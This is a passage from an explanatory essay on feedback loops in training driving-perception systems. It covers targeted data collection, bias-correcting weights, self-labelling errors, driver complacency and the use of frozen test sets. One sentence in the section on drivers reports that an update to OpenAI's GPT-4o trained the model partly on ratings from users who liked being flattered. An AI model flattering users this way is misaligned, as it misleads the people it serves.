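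Reports that don't depend on where the police go also reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If the rates are 10% and 11% and these reports get half the weight, the paper's formula gives the rarer condition 46.4% of the effort, close to the correct 47.6%. For a carmaker, the equivalent reports are police notices and footage from school-bus cameras. But the formula assumes that outside reports reflect the true rates, and crash reports probably don't.

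In driving, a successful fix makes failures rarer, so searches find fewer of them and effort can move elsewhere. The model leaves this out because its crime rates never change. Its other limit still applies, since nobody can draw a colour that isn't in the urn. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) notes a similar limit in an earlier search tool for driving data, which works only for known classes.

### What targeted data improve and what they distort

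Repeated targeting can still produce large gains. In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three rounds of targeting, using generated video instead of new field clips. In each round, they picked 75 validation scenes on which a camera-based detector did badly and identified its weakest classes. An AI agent then added objects from those classes, or bad weather, to similar training scenes, and the team retrained the detector.

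Mean average precision rose from 39.8 with real data alone to 44.2 after one round and 46.0 after three. Regenerating the whole training set without targeting used about twice as many generated frames but reached only 41.9. The team used the same 150 validation scenes to choose targets and to measure the gains. Although the agent never edited those scenes, the choice of targets tailored the training data to them, so the gain on unseen roads may be smaller.

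Targeted data also distort estimates. If engineers label mostly difficult clips, the average error on those clips overstates the average error in all driving. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that correct for this when a program picks M clips, one after another, from a pool of N. If the program had probability q of making its m-th pick, that clip's weight is

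1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1].

Suppose a company labels 100 clips from a pool of 10,000. The first clip picked gets a weight of 0.11 if it was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 9.9 if it was a tenth as likely. Weighting fully corrects for how the clips were selected only if every clip in the pool has some chance of selection, and it can't account for clips that the cars never uploaded.

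The weights removed the bias in the paper's experiments and improved the training of a simple linear model. Neural networks did about as well or slightly worse with them. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look too small, while a surplus of difficult examples makes the error look too large. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. The networks classified small pictures of digits and clothes, so the result may not hold for driving software. Still, the paper sensibly advises using the weights when evaluating a model and being more cautious about using them in training.

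### Models that learn their labeller's mistakes

When a company trains its onboard perception on auto-labels, the onboard system comes to share the offboard system's errors. Suppose the onboard system misses 10,000 pedestrians, including all 5,000 that the offboard system misses. Comparing the two systems exposes the other 5,000. After retraining, the onboard system misses 6,000, including the same 5,000 that the offboard system misses, so the comparison exposes only 1,000. The comparison now exposes 80% fewer errors, but the onboard system misses only 40% fewer pedestrians.

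The feedback is more direct when a model labels its own training data. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025) adapted a detector from one driving dataset, Cityscapes, to another, BDD100K, without human labels for BDD100K. The detector reached a mean average precision of 35.3 with labels from an averaged copy of itself and 47.8 with labels from a separate, much larger model.

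In another run, the detector started with the larger model's labels and then switched to its own. Its score was 43.3 just before the switch and fell steadily afterwards, even though human-labelled Cityscapes images remained in the training data. Lavoie and colleagues attribute the decline to confusion between classes, especially rare ones. The detector's own labels were poor for trucks, buses and motorcycles from the start, and they got worse as training continued. Alternating between the larger model's labels and the detector's own gave a score of 47.3.

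Retraining a detector on its own labels can reinforce its errors even when those labels have high confidence. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that most of one lidar detector's high-confidence "pedestrians" were other things, such as poles and signs, and that training on these labels biased the model. Self-training also tends to favour near and large objects, according to *Approaching Outside* (2024), which proposes resampling the labels to compensate.

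A model can also do better than its labels. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) retrained four detectors, originally trained on data from cars, on auto-labelled data from a bicycle in Munich. The auto-labels scored 63.9 against human-verified labels, and the retrained detectors scored between 71.8 and 77.2. This is plausible if many of the labelling errors are inconsistent, because a network cannot easily learn errors that follow no pattern. It can learn consistent errors, such as a pole that is always labelled "pedestrian".

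The Munich experiment covered only one round of retraining and 86 test frames. Its annotators also worked by correcting the auto-labels, so they could have overlooked objects that the auto-labels missed.

Waymo combines automatic and human labels. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained perception models on about 50 million examples, mostly auto-labelled, and then on 600,000 human-labelled segments. For one model, the auto-labelled stage raised the score on Waymo's public benchmark from 66.8 to 71.5, and the much smaller human-labelled stage raised it to 75.7. Adding more auto-labelled data brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes partly to label quality.

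### Drivers who come to trust the software

Better software can make drivers less likely to catch the failures that remain. Suppose one version has 1,000 perception failures in a month and drivers take over in 20% of them, which gives 200 takeovers. The next version has 500 failures, but drivers have relaxed and take over in only 10%, which gives 50. Takeovers have fallen by 75% and failures by 50%. Engineers who still assume that drivers take over in 20% of failures will estimate 250 failures from those 50 takeovers, half the true number.

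The evidence for this loop is indirect. Mueller and colleagues' survey and the MIT study of Autopilot both found signs that drivers were less attentive with a system on. Neither compared one software version with the next, so the size of the effect between releases is unknown. Drivers who trust a new version may also use it on harder roads, which would increase failures per mile.

User feedback can also reinforce a failure, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o update trained the model partly on ratings from users who liked being flattered.

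### Releases that make old evidence out of date

A release can fix one condition and create another. After Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, some cars drove past stopped school buses. Benchmarks show milder trade-offs. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, regenerating the training set raised the overall score but lowered the score for bicycles. When the Waymo team increased one model's input from four frames to eight, its overall score rose from 75.7 to 76.4, while its score for cyclists fell from 76.5 to 76.1. That fall is small enough to be chance, but anyone checking only the overall score would also miss a larger one.

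Old clips can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the old and new versions each fail in 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and their failures are independent. If the company saved only the clips in which the old version failed, the new version will handle about 99% of them correctly. The problem will look nearly fixed, although the new version fails as often on the road as the old one did. To find the new failures, engineers also need clips that the old version handled well.

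### Safeguards and what they cost

Collecting a fixed share of the data at random keeps some effort on conditions that past findings give no reason to search. Most random clips show nothing wrong, however, and the same hours spent on flagged clips would usually find more failures.

A frozen test set lets engineers compare software versions. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which describes a general vision model, uses a fixed monitoring set that is kept out of training and threshold setting. A company that freezes a test set pays for labels it can never train on, and the set gradually becomes outdated as the fleet enters new cities. Scores are also unreliable for conditions with few examples. With 20 examples, one extra miss lowers the hit rate from 90% to 85%. And if engineers choose every release by its score on the same set, they gradually tailor the software to it.

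Human labels for a sample can expose errors that the onboard and offboard systems share, but a few corrections have little effect on training unless engineers give them extra weight. In a supplementary test of the automatic data engine for driving described in *AIDE*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) added 10 to 30 human-corrected images to a large auto-labelled set. They warn that sampling all the images equally causes problems. For example, 30 corrected images added to 10,000 auto-labelled ones would make up 0.3% of the training examples. Some earlier lidar methods keep a fixed ratio, such as one human-labelled example for each auto-labelled one, which limits how much auto-labelled data they can use.

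*WeVisOne-VL* changes a label only after review and leaves unresolved cases out of training. This keeps bad labels out, but in a driving fleet the unresolved cases could include the strangest objects, so engineers would need to store them.

Old upload triggers should keep running after a fix. If engineers switch one off, its clips stop arriving whether or not the fix worked. A trigger left on will mostly return scenes that the car now handles correctly, which let engineers calculate failures per encounter. But each trigger's classifier occupies one of the limited places on the car (40 in the example in Tesla's patent), and the clips take up bandwidth and reviewers' time. Engineers can save bandwidth and time by uploading only one match in ten, chosen at random. Retraining the classifiers to match a new perception network makes counts from before and after a release harder to compare.

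Restarting the counts at each release prevents a company from crediting new software with the old version's record, but it discards a lot of statistical evidence. After 100 million miles without a particular failure, a company can be 95% confident that the failure occurs less than once per 33 million miles. If it restarts the count and drives two million miles a week without the failure, after four weeks it can rule out only rates above one per 2.7 million miles. With monthly releases, it could never rule out much lower rates. It could give old miles partial weight when a release changes little, but engineers cannot know the right weight for a weakness that the release has just introduced.
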